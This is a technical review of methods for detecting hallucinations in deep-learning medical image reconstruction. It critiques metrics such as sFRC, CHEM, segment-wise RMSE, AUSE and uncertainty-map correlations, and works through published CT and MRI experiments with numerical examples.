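Kim and colleagues deliberately created hallucinations in brain MRI reconstructions. As a diffusion model reconstructs an image, their algorithm alters chosen patches 16 to 24 pixels wide, pushing them either away from the measured data, or away from the true image while still fitting the data. The diffusion model keeps the result realistic. They produced 2,900 hallucinated images, with masks marking the exact location of the hallucinations, and 1,450 ordinary reconstructions. Two experts asked to distinguish hallucinated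 images from ordinary ones were right 50.5% of the time.

The researchers used these labels to test the usual quality scores by AUC, the chance that a hallucinated image gets a worse score than an ordinary one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.50. The AUC for PSNR was 0.59 for hallucinations that contradict the data and 0.51 for those that fit it. For SSIM, it was 0.52 and 0.40.

Hallucinations created on purpose may differ from those that networks produce on their own. A detector trained on the former, using only the output and the measurements, had an AUC of 0.91 on new examples that contradict the measurements and 0.77 on those that fit them. On real outputs from three other networks, its AUC was 0.73. Those outputs were also labeled by hand, so the labels may account for some of the drop.

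### Comparing patches by spatial frequency

Kc, Zeng and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration propose a way to compute labels for images that nobody has tampered with in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026). Their method compares small patches of the output with the same patches of a reference image, one level of detail at a time.

The Fourier transform splits a patch into wave patterns of different frequencies. Let F be the transform of the output patch and G that of the reference patch. For all the waves of about the same frequency q, which form a ring in the transformed image, the Fourier ring correlation is

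FRC(q) = Σ F·G* / √(Σ|F|² · Σ|G|²),

where G* is the complex conjugate of G. A value of 1 means that the patches have the same pattern at that level of detail, up to overall strength, and 0 means that their patterns are unrelated. The curve usually starts near 1 for coarse shapes and falls for fine detail, where noise dominates. sFRC records the frequency at which the curve drops below a set level, 0.5 for CT, and flags the patch if this happens too early.

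To define "too early", Kc and colleagues marked hallucinations in five CT images, with advice from a medical officer, and set the limit just above the highest drop-off frequency among the marked patches. This limit therefore catches every marked example, but it ignores correct patches, so it doesn't control false alarms. The rule gave 0.35 cycles per millimetre, which they lowered to 0.33. With the lower limit, a patch fails if the match breaks down for patterns that repeat every 3 mm or more.

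The main CT test used networks that restore images after a fourfold loss of resolution. SRGAN and SR-WGAN are both trained against a second network that tries to distinguish their outputs from real images. Bicubic interpolation is a simple formula that needs no training. The test covered 188 slices from one patient, cut into 12,032 patches. It used a smooth version of the images, similar to SRGAN's training images, and a sharper version unlike them.

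| Method | Smooth: PSNR (dB) | Smooth: patches flagged | Sharp: PSNR (dB) | Sharp: patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | 33.9 | 36.8% | 32.9 | 39.0% |
| SRGAN | 36.7 | 3.7% | 33.7 | 6.5% |
| SR-WGAN | 39.9 | 4.2% | 36.1 | 7.5% |

SRGAN had more flagged patches on unfamiliar images (787) than on familiar ones (451), as expected. In one flagged patch it had turned fat into air, and radiologists look for even small amounts of air in unexpected places. SR-WGAN had a higher PSNR than SRGAN but more flags. Kc and colleagues say SR-WGAN may hallucinate more or may trigger more false alarms.

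An sFRC flag means that a patch's medium-sized detail doesn't match the reference, for whatever reason. Bicubic interpolation has up to ten times as many flagged patches as the networks, even though it mostly blurs, and few people would call blur hallucination. sFRC also missed several visibly wrong patches in one slice, but it flagged the same regions in neighbouring slices.

The regions sFRC flags also depend on its limit and patch size. On a CT image reconstructed from 36 views, it flagged nothing with a limit of 0.33 and 64 × 64 patches. With a limit of 0.50 and 48 × 48 patches, it flagged several regions, and a medical officer confirmed errors there, including altered bowel and missing boundaries between muscles. Kc and colleagues suggest varying the limit and plotting the results as a curve, which would be more informative than one count.

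### Errors larger than expected

CHEM, introduced by Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, counts only the part of an error that exceeds a calibrated interval. It first breaks the output and the true image into wavelets, or into shearlets, which are similar building blocks that also capture direction. Each block has a coefficient that gives its strength. If c is the coefficient in the output, t the true one and R the half-width of the interval, the score is

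min{ max(|c − t| − R, 0), θ },

where θ is a cap that stops one coefficient from dominating the average. With c = 0.5, t = 0.9 and R = 0.15, the error is 0.4 and the score is 0.25. Conformal calibration sets R so that the interval contains the true coefficient in at least 99% of cases. Because the formula contains t, CHEM can compare networks on a test set but can't check a new scan.

Li and colleagues tested CHEM on galaxy images and photographs, not on CT. On blurred galaxy images, a small network called Learnlets had about the same squared error as a U-Net but a much lower CHEM score. As the U-Net trained, its training loss kept falling while its CHEM score began to rise. On enlarged photographs, the diffusion method DPS had a low average squared error but some very high CHEM scores.

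The interval also hides some of the hallucinations CHEM is meant to find, because CHEM treats frequent ones as expected error. Suppose a network adds a false detail at a certain coefficient in 5% of images. The interval can miss at most 1% of cases, so it must be wide enough to cover at least four fifths of these false details, and CHEM gives the covered ones a score of zero.

Li and colleagues also compared several maps of one galaxy image: CHEM, the null map of Bhadra and colleagues, and an uncertainty map made by the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues. They measured how much the highest-scoring tenth of pixels overlapped between maps. Their figures imply that any two maps of different kinds shared between 13% and 29% of those pixels, compared with 10% expected by chance. An uncertainty map that scores well against one version of the ground truth could therefore score badly against another.

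### Small structures that disappear

Losing a small structure barely changes an error averaged over the whole image. *Structure-Aware Metrics for the Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction Algorithms* (Eulig, Maier and Kachelrieß, 2025) gives every structure the same weight, regardless of size. It uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose network for outlining objects, to divide the true image into segments, and assigns pixels in overlapping outlines to the smaller segment. It then computes the root-mean-square error (RMSE) inside each segment and takes either the average or the maximum over all segments.

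Suppose a 512 × 512 image has noise of 20 HU, and a 25-pixel nodule that differs from its surroundings by 100 HU has vanished. The RMSE of the whole image rises from 20 to only 20.02 HU, while the RMSE of the nodule's segment rises from 20 to 102 HU. If the image has 40 segments, the average of their RMSEs rises from 20 to about 22 HU, which is easier to notice than the change in whole-image RMSE.

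Eulig and colleagues tested this by erasing progressively more liver vessels from CT scans, then adding random noise. The erased vessels made up at most 0.01% of a patient's voxels. With strong noise, RMSE and PSNR often did not show which image had lost more vessels, and SSIM was no better than chance. The segment average was more reliable. The maximum was sensitive to the loss of any vessel but not to the number missing.

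In *AI in CT Image Formation*, a talk from March 2026, Kachelrieß applied segment errors to a denoised chest scan with 15,547 segments. In 3.4% of them, or about 530, the network's image was further from the high-dose reference than the noisy input was. Blur can also increase the error, so not all of these segments contain hallucinations, but they are obvious places to look. The method is meant to detect only removed structures. An invented structure has no segment in the true image, so its error is diluted in the larger segment around it.

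*Are Pixel-Wise Metrics Reliable for Computerized Tomography Reconstruction?* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same weakness in sparse-view CT. Lin, Li and colleagues found that PSNR and SSIM often miss the loss of small or thin anatomical structures, so they use scores for how completely a reconstruction preserves organs and other structures.

### Does the map rank the pixels correctly?

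Once the truth is fixed, the simplest comparison is a correlation. Let u be a pixel's uncertainty and e its absolute error. The Pearson correlation is

r = cov(u, e) / (σ_u·σ_e),

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation over the pixels. It is 1 if the points (u, e) lie on a rising straight line, and a few extreme pixels can change it a lot. The Spearman correlation replaces each value by its rank and then uses the same formula, so it measures only whether more uncertain pixels tend to have larger errors. The 0.68 that Barba and colleagues found for walnut scans is a Pearson correlation, and their Spearman correlation was 0.74.

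Oala and colleagues divide the Pearson correlation by the network's mean squared error to get the performance-weighted correlation coefficient (PWCC). They wanted to avoid rewarding a poor network that is uncertain everywhere. But the PWCC mixes the quality of the uncertainty map with that of the image. A correlation of 0.4 with an error of 0.001 gives 400, and so does a correlation of 0.8 with an error of 0.002, though the second map is much better. The PWCC also depends on the units of brightness, and scans with the smallest errors dominate its average.

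The area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE) comes from a different procedure. Remove the most uncertain pixels step by step and record the average error of those that remain. If the map is good, this average falls quickly. Then repeat the procedure, removing the pixels with the largest true errors first, which gives the best possible curve. With E_u(α) and E_best(α) for the two averages after removing a share α of the pixels, and E(0) for the average at the start,

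AUSE = (1/E(0)) · ∫₀¹ [E_u(α) − E_best(α)] dα.

A perfect ordering gives an AUSE of 0. Some researchers don't divide by E(0), but *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026) points out that the raw area then depends on both the size of the errors and the quality of the ranking. Doubling every error would double the raw area. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) notes that AUSE, unlike Spearman correlation, penalises a misplaced large error more than a misplaced small one.

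Partly for this reason, *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) recommends AUSE and advises against Spearman correlation. Some of its evidence is doubtful, though. In one test an ensemble had an almost perfect AUSE of 0.007 but a Spearman correlation of −0.04, when such a good ordering should have given a correlation near 1.

One of their other results shows that a poor value of any ranking score doesn't always mean that the map is wrong. When the noise was equally strong everywhere, even the exact error distribution had a Spearman correlation of about 0 and an AUSE of 0.59. The correct uncertainty is then the same at every point, so it can't predict which points have the larger errors.

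### Alarms and the size of errors

A hospital would probably use the map as an alarm, which requires two thresholds. A pixel counts as bad if its error exceeds the first, and the alarm flags it if its uncertainty score exceeds the second. The detection rate is the share of bad pixels flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good pixels flagged. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both rates. The AUC summarises performance across all alarm thresholds, but a hospital must choose one, and the alarm can be useless at that threshold even if the AUC is good.

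Bad pixels are rare, so a map with a false-alarm rate under 10% can still flag more good pixels than bad ones, as happened with the walnut scans.

Coverage, the share of true values inside the intervals, tests whether the uncertainties have the right size. A map can have good coverage and still rank pixels badly by error, or rank them well and have poor coverage. Suppose four pixels have errors of 4, 5, 6 and 7 and uncertainties of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The ranking is perfect, but intervals of the output plus or minus the uncertainty miss every true value. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026) describes this kind of failure in predictions of extreme river flow. A radiologist can use a good ranking to decide where to look first, but needs uncertainties of the right size to decide whether an error could change a measurement.

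### Ten pixels

An example image has six background pixels and four foreground pixels. The background has zero error and zero uncertainty. In the foreground, the errors are 4, 5, 6 and 7 and the corresponding uncertainties are 7, 6, 5 and 4, so the map ranks the foreground pixels in exactly the reverse order of their errors.

| Score | Whole image | Foreground only |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.87 | −1 |
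| Spearman correlation | 0.85 | −1 |
| AUSE (random ordering in brackets) | 0.06 (0.75) | 0.27 (0.14) |
| AUC for finding errors of 6 or more | 0.75 | 0 |
| Coverage of output ± uncertainty | 80% | 50% |

The errors and the uncertainties both average 2.2. The covariance sum is 116 − 10·2.2² = 67.6, and the sum of squared deviations is 126 − 10·2.2² = 77.6 for each, so the Pearson correlation is r = 67.6/77.6 = 0.87. All of this positive correlation comes from the contrast between the background and the object. Adding 90 more background pixels raises r to 0.92, even though the object is unchanged.

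AUSE is as misleading as correlation in this example. Over the whole image, removing pixels in order of mapped uncertainty gives a curve close to the ideal, because the four foreground pixels are removed before the background. Within the foreground alone, this order does worse than removing pixels at random.

Calibration wouldn't reveal the problem either. Multiplying every uncertainty by 1.75 raises coverage to 100% in both regions but leaves the foreground ranking exactly backwards.

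The same effect can occur between images. If one scan has small errors and low uncertainty throughout and another has large errors and high uncertainty, pooling their pixels gives a high correlation even if the map can't locate errors within either scan. *SLURP* (2021) distinguishes between computing AUSE for each image and then averaging, and computing it over all the pixels of a dataset. The average over images is the relevant score for locating a false structure.

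### Comparing the map before and after a change

An ordinary uncertainty map responds to many things, such as noise, edges and missing views. To test whether it also responds to a false structure, Oala and colleagues computed the map for the clean input z and the altered input z′ and took the difference |u(z′) − u(z)|. Subtracting removes what the two maps share and leaves the effect of the alteration. They then correlated the difference with the change in the output or with the mask of the inserted object.

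This is good experimental design, but a hospital would have only the altered map, with no clean map to subtract. Suppose five pixels have uncertainties of 0.10, 0.10, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, with the first two higher because they lie on an edge. An alteration at the third pixel raises its uncertainty to 0.03. The difference map is zero everywhere else, so its correlation with the mask is 1. The altered map by itself has a correlation of −0.24 with the mask because uncertainty is still much higher at the edge than at the artifact, so a doctor using that map would check the edge.

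A hospital can't compute the difference, because it has only the scanner's input and no clean copy to compare it with. Oala and colleagues acknowledge that the artifact's effect can't be isolated this way in use, and add that the ordinary map also captures other sources of uncertainty. The ordinary map can therefore flag more kinds of problems, but a particular artifact is harder to pick out in it.

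The absolute value also hides whether uncertainty rose or fell. If an attack lowers the uncertainty at the false structure from 0.10 to 0.02, the difference is 0.08, the same as for a rise from 0.02 to 0.10. The correlation is then high even though the map's uncertainty is lowest where the image is false. A signed difference would distinguish the two cases.

### What a fair test would report

A fair test would score the map computed from a single input, as a user would see it, and report the before-and-after result separately. It would state which ground truth it used and how large an error had to be to count. If the test uses inserted objects, the network should reconstruct some of them correctly. Otherwise, the test can't show whether the map flags errors or just unfamiliar objects. The test should also include clean scans to measure how often the map raises false alarms.

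Scores should cover the foreground and small structures as well as the whole image. *When Uncertainty Fails to Localize Error* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reconstruction and the uncertainty map fixed and changes only the region scored. It defines the foreground as the voxels above 5% of the reference's peak attenuation and repeats the comparison at 1%, 2% and 10%, so that the result doesn't depend on one cutoff. An intensity cutoff can't separate one organ from another, so a test of lesion detection would also need outlines of the lesions.

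Ranking and calibration need separate metrics. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the two and say that nobody has validated their scores as calibrated estimates of error. A simple baseline is just as important, because errors often concentrate at edges and a map that only marks edges may score well. Zhao and colleagues compare their full error predictor with one that is trained on the same voxels but uses only the image and its geometry.

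Finally, the margin of error should reflect the number of patients or objects, not the number of pixels. Barba and colleagues give p < 10⁻¹⁰ for their correlations, but a 256³ volume has almost 17 million voxels. With that many independent voxels, even a correlation of 0.01 would give a p-value far below 10⁻¹⁰. But neighbouring voxels share structures and errors, so the p-value can't show whether the map would work on another walnut. Zhao and colleagues instead train on all scenes but one, test on the one left out, and compute their intervals by resampling whole scenes.

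## Detection tests with interval networks on denoising and CT

In 2020, Macdonald and colleagues ran what seem to be the first direct tests of whether uncertainty maps reveal false structures. They started from the claim that reconstruction networks may be unstable whatever their design, and asked whether users could at least detect the failures. They compared three of the scores explained earlier: the width of an interval network's output, the variation between dropout runs, and the variance that a ProbOut network predicts. In a 2021 journal paper, Oala and colleagues reported the CT results again and added tests on ordinary errors and on one-dimensional signals. The 2020 paper won the award for best scientific contribution at the medical imaging conference BVM, according to *Making the use of AI systems safe* (2021), a notice from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD.

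### The images and the networks

For denoising, Macdonald and colleagues used greyscale photographs from the Berkeley Segmentation Dataset and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25 grey levels out of 255. They trained on small patches from 400 photographs and tested on 68 others. The denoiser had 17 convolutional layers and resembled DnCNN, but had twice as many channels and no batch normalisation (a step that rescales a network's internal values during training).

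The CT dataset had 2,580 slices of 512 × 512 pixels from ten patients. Eight patients provided the 2,036 training slices, one provided the 214 validation slices, and one provided the 330 test slices. The simulated scans had no noise but were missing 30 degrees of the 180-degree angular range, which mainly damages vertical edges. A U-Net then corrected the images reconstructed by filtered backprojection (FBP).

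The interval and dropout scores are computed for the same trained network. ProbOut requires a separate network, so its scores apply to different reconstructions.

### Making the false structures

For the adversarial test, Macdonald and colleagues chose a false output image t for each input z and searched for an altered input z′ that would produce it:

minimise ‖Φ(z′) − t‖₂² + λ·‖z′ − z‖₂², with every pixel of z′ between 0 and 1.

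The first term pulls the output towards the false image and the second keeps the input close to the original. In denoising, λ was 0.5 and t was the network's normal output with noise added to a random 50 × 50 patch, so the attack made the denoiser fail in that patch. In CT, t had a dark 50 × 50 square, made by subtracting 1.5 times the mean value of the reconstruction.

For CT, λ was 0, because the search found nearly invisible changes without the second term. The objective didn't limit the size of these changes, so this attack is hard to compare with those of Gandikota and colleagues or Genzel and colleagues, who fixed the size in advance.

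The test for atypical artifacts altered the inputs without an adversarial attack. For denoising, salt-and-pepper noise replaced the Gaussian noise in one half of each image. For CT, the silhouette of a peace dove was inserted into every test slice before the simulated scan, so its effect on the FBP image was physically correct.

### The results

These are the average Pearson correlations between the change in the uncertainty map and either the change in the output (adversarial) or the mask of the altered region (atypical), with standard deviations over three runs:

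| Score | Adversarial, denoising | Adversarial, CT | Atypical, denoising | Atypical, CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval network | 0.77 ± 0.008 | 0.56 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.006 | 0.52 ± 0.03 |
| Dropout | 0.20 ± 0.001 | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 0.26 ± 0.01 |
| ProbOut | 0.81 ± 0.002 | 0.48 ± 0.12 | 0.44 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.04 |

The interval network came first in three of the four tests, and ProbOut was slightly ahead in the fourth. The interval network's lead in the two atypical-artifact tests is large compared with the spread between runs. In the CT attack, it led ProbOut by only 0.08, while ProbOut's own results varied by 0.12.

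ProbOut may have done well on attacked photographs because the false structure there was noise. Both ProbOut and interval networks respond to noise, while dropout mostly doesn't, so the test may have measured sensitivity to noise as much as the ability to find false content.

### How much the correlations prove

A correlation of 0.56 can reflect a large difference here because the false CT square covers just under 1% of the pixels. Suppose the output changes evenly inside the square and nowhere else, and the change in uncertainty has the same standard deviation inside and outside it. Then a correlation of 0.56 means that the average change in uncertainty is about 7 standard deviations higher inside the square than outside. The difference is 5.6 standard deviations for ProbOut's correlation of 0.48 and 3 for dropout's 0.28. Someone who could compare the uncertainty maps from before and after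 the attack would probably find the square with any of the three methods.

The interval network's correlation of 0.69 in the salt-and-pepper test is weaker evidence of detection than it looks. Half of each picture keeps its original noise, and the network always gives the same uncertainty map for the same input. If the denoiser's filters span 3 × 3 pixels, as DnCNN's do, a change can affect the output of its 17 layers at most 17 pixels away, so the map stays exactly the same over most of the untouched half. Now suppose that the uncertainty in the altered half changes at random, by amounts that follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Because the test takes absolute values, these changes would give a correlation with the mask of 0.68. The interval network may well have raised the uncertainty in the altered half, but it could have scored about the same without doing so.

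The adversarial score has a related problem. Suppose a single output unit has an input z = 1, no bias, and a weight of 0.6 that can vary by 0.1 either way. It predicts 0.6, with an interval 0.2 wide. When the input changes, the width changes by a third as much as the prediction, so the correlation between the two changes is 1 whether the new prediction is right or wrong. A false dark spot would narrow the interval. Real networks are more complex, but part of the measured correlation could arise in this way.

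The tests lack a control, such as an inserted blood vessel that the network reconstructs correctly. A score that detects errors should change much less at the vessel than at the false square. Without this comparison, the tests show only that the maps react to altered content.

Dropout may also have been at a disadvantage because each of its maps comes from a limited number of random runs, so two maps of the same unaltered image differ slightly. The interval network and ProbOut involve no random runs. With roughly Gaussian outputs, the dropout variance at each pixel has a random error of about 13% for 128 runs and about 37% for 16. If the researchers drew new random selections for the altered input, this error affected the difference between the maps at every pixel and lowered the correlation. Using the same selections for both inputs would remove much of this error.

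### Limits of the CT tests

The attack changed the FBP image rather than the sinogram, which leaves a trace in limited-angle CT. Each projection supplies the image's wave patterns in one direction, so an FBP image from 150 degrees of data contains almost none in the missing 30 degrees, a sixth of all directions. If an attack spreads its changes evenly over all directions, a sixth of their energy falls where a real scan would put almost none. A simple filter could in principle detect such an input without an uncertainty map. An attack on the sinogram would leave no such trace, but Macdonald and colleagues didn't test one. They acknowledge that the realism of attacking after FBP is "arguable", but consider the simple setup sufficient for their purposes. The denoising attack doesn't have this problem.

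The U-Net was also easy to attack because it was trained on noise-free scans. Genzel and colleagues, including Macdonald and März, found that such training leaves networks unusually sensitive to small changes. Macdonald's later doctoral thesis, *The Reliability of Deep Learning for Signal and Image Processing*, reports that networks for such problems can be "remarkably robust" to adversarial perturbations. An attacker would have to change a robust network's input more to produce the same false square, which could make the square easier or harder to detect.

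A radiologist who saw a sharp dark square in an abdomen would not need an uncertainty map to distrust it. Oala and colleagues note that artifacts can be hard to spot because they tend to blend in with the rest of the image, but neither of their inserted CT shapes blends in. A false nodule or an erased vessel would have been a better test, since the map is most needed for hallucinations that look normal.

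In the dove test, by contrast, the interval network's correlation of 0.52 might understate how well its uncertainty map followed the actual errors. The missing angles smear the dove's edges beyond its outline in the FBP image, and the network may make errors there too. Correctly marking those errors lowers the map's correlation with the mask.

All 330 test slices come from one patient, so the standard deviations in the table measure variation between repeats of the experiment, not between patients. Neighbouring slices also look much alike, so 330 slices provide much less evidence than 330 patients would. The correlations cover the entire image, including the air. In another sparse-view CT test, Zhao and colleagues found that uncertainty can match error much less closely inside the object.

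Every adversarial and atypical test image contained an artifact, and the papers give no detection rates or false-alarm rates. The published correlations also don't measure how clearly the square or the dove stands out in the single map a hospital would have.

### Ordinary CT errors

The test on ordinary errors is closer to real use because it involves one map and one reconstruction. The only damage came from the missing angles, with no attack or inserted object. To measure how well each map matched the error map, Oala and colleagues used the performance-weighted correlation (PWCC), which divides the correlation by the mean squared error.

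| Score | PWCC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Interval network | 2211 ± 403 | 0.00074 |
| Dropout | 2170 ± 513 | 0.00074 |
| ProbOut | 190 ± 28 | 0.0067 |

The interval network's lead over dropout is 2%, far less than the variation between runs. Comparing them run by run would be more informative, because both scores describe the same networks and a run in which the network had a smaller error would raise both. On these averages, dropout located ordinary errors about as well as the interval network, although it did much worse on the artificial ones.

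ProbOut's PWCC here is less than a tenth of the other two methods' values, mostly because its images are less accurate. Its squared error is nine times as large, which by itself would divide the PWCC by nine. Correcting for this shrinks the interval network's advantage from a factor of 11.6 to about 1.3. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, ProbOut's error corresponds to a PSNR of about 21.7 dB, compared with 31.3 dB for the original network. The larger error is a good reason not to use this ProbOut network, but it has little to do with whether its uncertainty map finds errors.

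Even that correction is rough. Multiplying the interval network's PWCC by its mean squared error should give an ordinary correlation, which can't exceed 1, but it gives 1.64. The slices with the smallest errors evidently dominate the average. Ordinary correlations would have been easier to interpret, but they can't be recovered from the published figures.

The maps also differed in ways that the PWCC doesn't show. In an example from Oala and colleagues' March 2020 paper, the interval and dropout maps both marked a badly reconstructed region and a false edge, but the interval map also marked other places where brightness varied strongly. These extra marks would be distracting unless the reconstruction had errors there too. A plain edge detector would mark many of the same places, so it would have been a natural baseline.

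### One-dimensional signals and the direction of errors

To see how the scores respond to noise, Oala and colleagues built a simpler problem in which a network recovers blurred signals of 512 values. Each signal is flat except for jumps at random positions. The forward operator multiplies the signal's j-th wave pattern, counting from the slowest, by

((512 − j)/511)⁸.

The slowest pattern passes unchanged, one in the middle keeps about 0.4% of its strength, and the fastest disappears. The experiment used 1,600 signals for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing, and dropout was run 64 times per signal.

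They then added Gaussian noise, either to the measurements alone or to both the measurements and the true signals. The interval width reflected independent noise, ProbOut's score did so to a lesser degree, and dropout's score did not.

The bias intervals that account for noise in the true signals can change only during training, so the interval network must have been trained on data with that noise. This is useful for estimating how noisy a known kind of data is, but it doesn't show whether a trained network would detect unexpected noise in a new scan. The result also concerns the average uncertainty of a signal, not where the errors are.

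Oala and colleagues also used these signals to test whether the intervals indicate the direction of an error. The true value lay on the wider side of the interval in about 62% to 75% of cases, depending on how lopsided the interval was. This was slightly more often than in CT, where the lowest figure was 57%. At that rate, a doctor who followed the indicated direction at every pixel would be wrong 43% of the time.

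Neither paper reports testing this on the false dark squares, where the correct values were known to be brighter. If the intervals there had extended further above the output than below it, a user could have learned how to correct the image as well as where to distrust it.

### Discrepancies between the papers

The two published papers describe the computation of the CT results differently. The 2020 detection paper reports 16 dropout runs and uses the variance as the score for dropout and ProbOut, while the 2021 paper reports 128 runs and uses the standard deviation. Yet their correlations are identical, including the spread between runs. Changing from variance to standard deviation would normally change a Pearson correlation, so both papers almost certainly report the same computation, and one of them describes it wrongly.

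The number of repetitions is also unclear. The March 2020 paper reports the same PWCC values and errors as the 2021 paper but attributes them to four repetitions instead of three. None of this affects the interval network's correlations, since its score is the interval width in every version. It matters more for dropout, because a map from 16 runs is much noisier than one from 128, and a reader can't tell which of them the interval network outperformed.

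In slides for a July 2020 workshop, Oala and colleagues list two practical problems they had yet to solve, handling activation functions other than ReLU and handling batch normalisation. The second problem may be why their denoiser leaves out batch normalisation, which DnCNN normally includes. It looks solvable, since batch normalisation is a fixed scaling after training and can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

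### Later tests

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of these experiments, but two later studies address parts of the question. Angermann, Göppel and Haltmeier (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Null Space Networks for Data-Consistent Image Reconstruction*, come closest on limited-angle CT. Their network changes only the null-space part of a classical reconstruction, so its image stays consistent with the data. Like ProbOut, it has a second output for uncertainty, and training minimises

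|error|/σ + log(2σ)

at each pixel, so the best σ equals the average absolute error.

Angermann and colleagues trained their network on 2,000 simple artificial objects, with 60 projections over 120 degrees, then added a square of an unfamiliar material to two test objects. The uncertainty maps clearly marked the square. But it was also visible in the reconstructions, which they describe as reliable, so the maps may have marked an unfamiliar object that the network had reconstructed well. They show these results as example images and report no detection score or adversarial test.

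Their results do suggest that ProbOut's large error was avoidable. Adding the uncertainty output to their best CT network lowered its PSNR from 37.9 to 37.1 dB, compared with a loss of nearly 10 dB in the interval-network study. On knee MRI, accuracy hardly changed. In the MRI tests, salt-and-pepper noise in small parts of two images also produced high uncertainty there, and adding noise to the measurements of 100 slices raised both the average uncertainty and the average error.

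Dropout did much better when the task was only to detect whether a whole image was unfamiliar. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, Bhutto, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained AUTOMAP on brain MRI and tested it on 5,000 new brain images and 5,000 knee images. The variance between 50 dropout runs separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.953 for the variance between five separately trained networks. Their own simpler method, which added slight noise to the input four times and measured how much the outputs varied, did best, with an AUC of 0.999.

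This was a much easier task than finding a dove in a CT slice, because knees and brains are very different and the knee images also came from another collection with different scan settings. Dropout can evidently detect some unfamiliar scans, even if its map is poor at locating what is unfamiliar in them. A hospital could respond to such a warning by switching to a classical reconstruction for the whole scan, but a radiologist would still not know which structure to doubt.

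## Why uncertainty maps miss errors inside the anatomy

An uncertainty map can score well just by separating an object from the air around it, as the ten-pixel example showed. In sparse-view CT, Zhao and colleagues found that the maps ranked errors very well over the whole volume but little better than chance inside the object.

### One map, two regions

The benchmark has 15 scenes, including a chest, a foot, a beetle and a bonsai, each with 25 views and a grid of 256³ voxels. The reconstruction method, Radiative Gaussian splatting, represents the object as a sum of tens of thousands of soft blobs. It adjusts each blob's position, shape and density until the calculated projections match the measured ones. It fits each scan separately, so unlike the networks in earlier sections, it uses no training images.

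To get an uncertainty map, Zhao and colleagues let each blob's density vary at random around its fitted value and replace negative densities with zero. If blob i adds gᵢ to a voxel per unit of density, and its density has variance vᵢ, the voxel's variance is

σ² = Σᵢ gᵢ²·vᵢ.

For example, two blobs with g of 0.5 and 0.2 and density variances of 4 and 25 give 1 + 1 = 2. Zhao and colleagues also tried log-normal densities, which are never negative, and an ensemble of five ordinary reconstructions from independent runs. These are the median rank correlations between uncertainty and error:

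| Uncertainty map | Whole volume | Object only |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian densities, negatives replaced with zero | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Log-normal densities | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.85 | 0.20 |

A rank correlation of 0.85 means roughly that, of two voxels picked at random, the one with the higher uncertainty has the larger error 83% of the time. At 0.11 this drops to 54%, and a coin toss would give 50%. (The conversion assumes that uncertainty and error are related like two correlated Gaussian variables.)

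Sampling noise doesn't explain the drop, because the formula for σ² involves no random runs. When Zhao and colleagues drew 512 random volumes instead, the correlation inside the chest was 0.080, compared with 0.081 from the formula, so more sampling wouldn't help.

The choice of cutoff for the object doesn't explain the drop in correlation either. When the object included everything above 1% of peak brightness, the correlation was 0.23 for the Gaussian densities and 0.36 for the ensemble. At 10%, it was 0.10 and 0.16. A higher cutoff removes more of the faint voxels near the air, and with them some of the easy contrast. Errors at the surface also can't account for the whole drop. In a separate check, Zhao and colleagues defined the object from the reconstruction itself and kept only voxels more than five steps inside it, and the average correlation was still only 0.20.

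The formula holds the blobs' positions and shapes fixed, so it leaves out uncertainty about where an edge lies. The ensemble can capture this uncertainty because each run finds its own positions and shapes. This may be why the ensemble did somewhat better inside the object.

### Where the high correlation comes from

Zhao and colleagues split the covariance between uncertainty u and error e into two parts:

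Cov(u, e) = average covariance within regions + covariance between the regions' averages.

The average weights each region by its share of the voxels. In the ten-pixel example, uncertainty and error don't vary in the background, so their covariance there is 0. In the foreground it is −1.25, which contributes −0.5 at a weight of 40%. Uncertainty and error both average 0 in the background, 5.5 in the foreground and 2.2 overall, so the between-region part is 0.6·2.2² + 0.4·3.3² = 7.26. The total covariance is 7.26 − 0.5 = 6.76, and it is positive only because of the contrast between the regions.

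For the real scans, Zhao and colleagues used three regions: background up to 1% of the peak brightness, a transition zone from 1% to 5%, and foreground above 5%. For the Gaussian-density map, differences between these regions accounted for a median of 81% of the covariance. Replacing every uncertainty score with the average for its region would leave that 81% unchanged, but the map would no longer show where in the object the errors are.

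The 81% applies to the raw covariance, so it can't be used to split the rank correlation of 0.85. But sorting voxels by region can alone produce a rank correlation that large. Suppose each of the three regions holds a third of the voxels, and both uncertainty and error are always lowest in the background and highest in the foreground. The rank correlation is then 0.89, even if the order within each region is random.

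### Errors that every reconstruction shares

Regional contrast explains why the whole-volume score is high, but not why the ranking inside the object is so poor. To investigate the poor ranking, Zhao and colleagues looked at which errors several reconstructions share.

Take one voxel with true value x. Let x̂ₖ be its value in reconstruction k, and let m be the average over all K reconstructions. Each error then has two parts:

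x̂ₖ − x = (m − x) + (x̂ₖ − m).

Squaring gives (m − x)² + 2(m − x)(x̂ₖ − m) + (x̂ₖ − m)². When we average this over the reconstructions, the middle term disappears, because the deviations x̂ₖ − m add up to zero. What remains is

average of (x̂ₖ − x)² = (m − x)² + average of (x̂ₖ − m)².

The mean squared error of an ensemble's members equals the squared error of their average plus their spread around that average. An ensemble map shows only the spread, which is calculated without the true value.

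Suppose five reconstructions give a voxel the values 12, 13, 13, 13 and 14, and the true value is 10. Their average is 13, so the mean squared error of 9.4 is the sum of the average's squared error, 9, and the variance, 0.4. The uncertainty map shows only the standard deviation, √0.4 or about 0.6, although the typical error is 3. If the true value were 13, the average would be exactly right and the map would still show 0.6.

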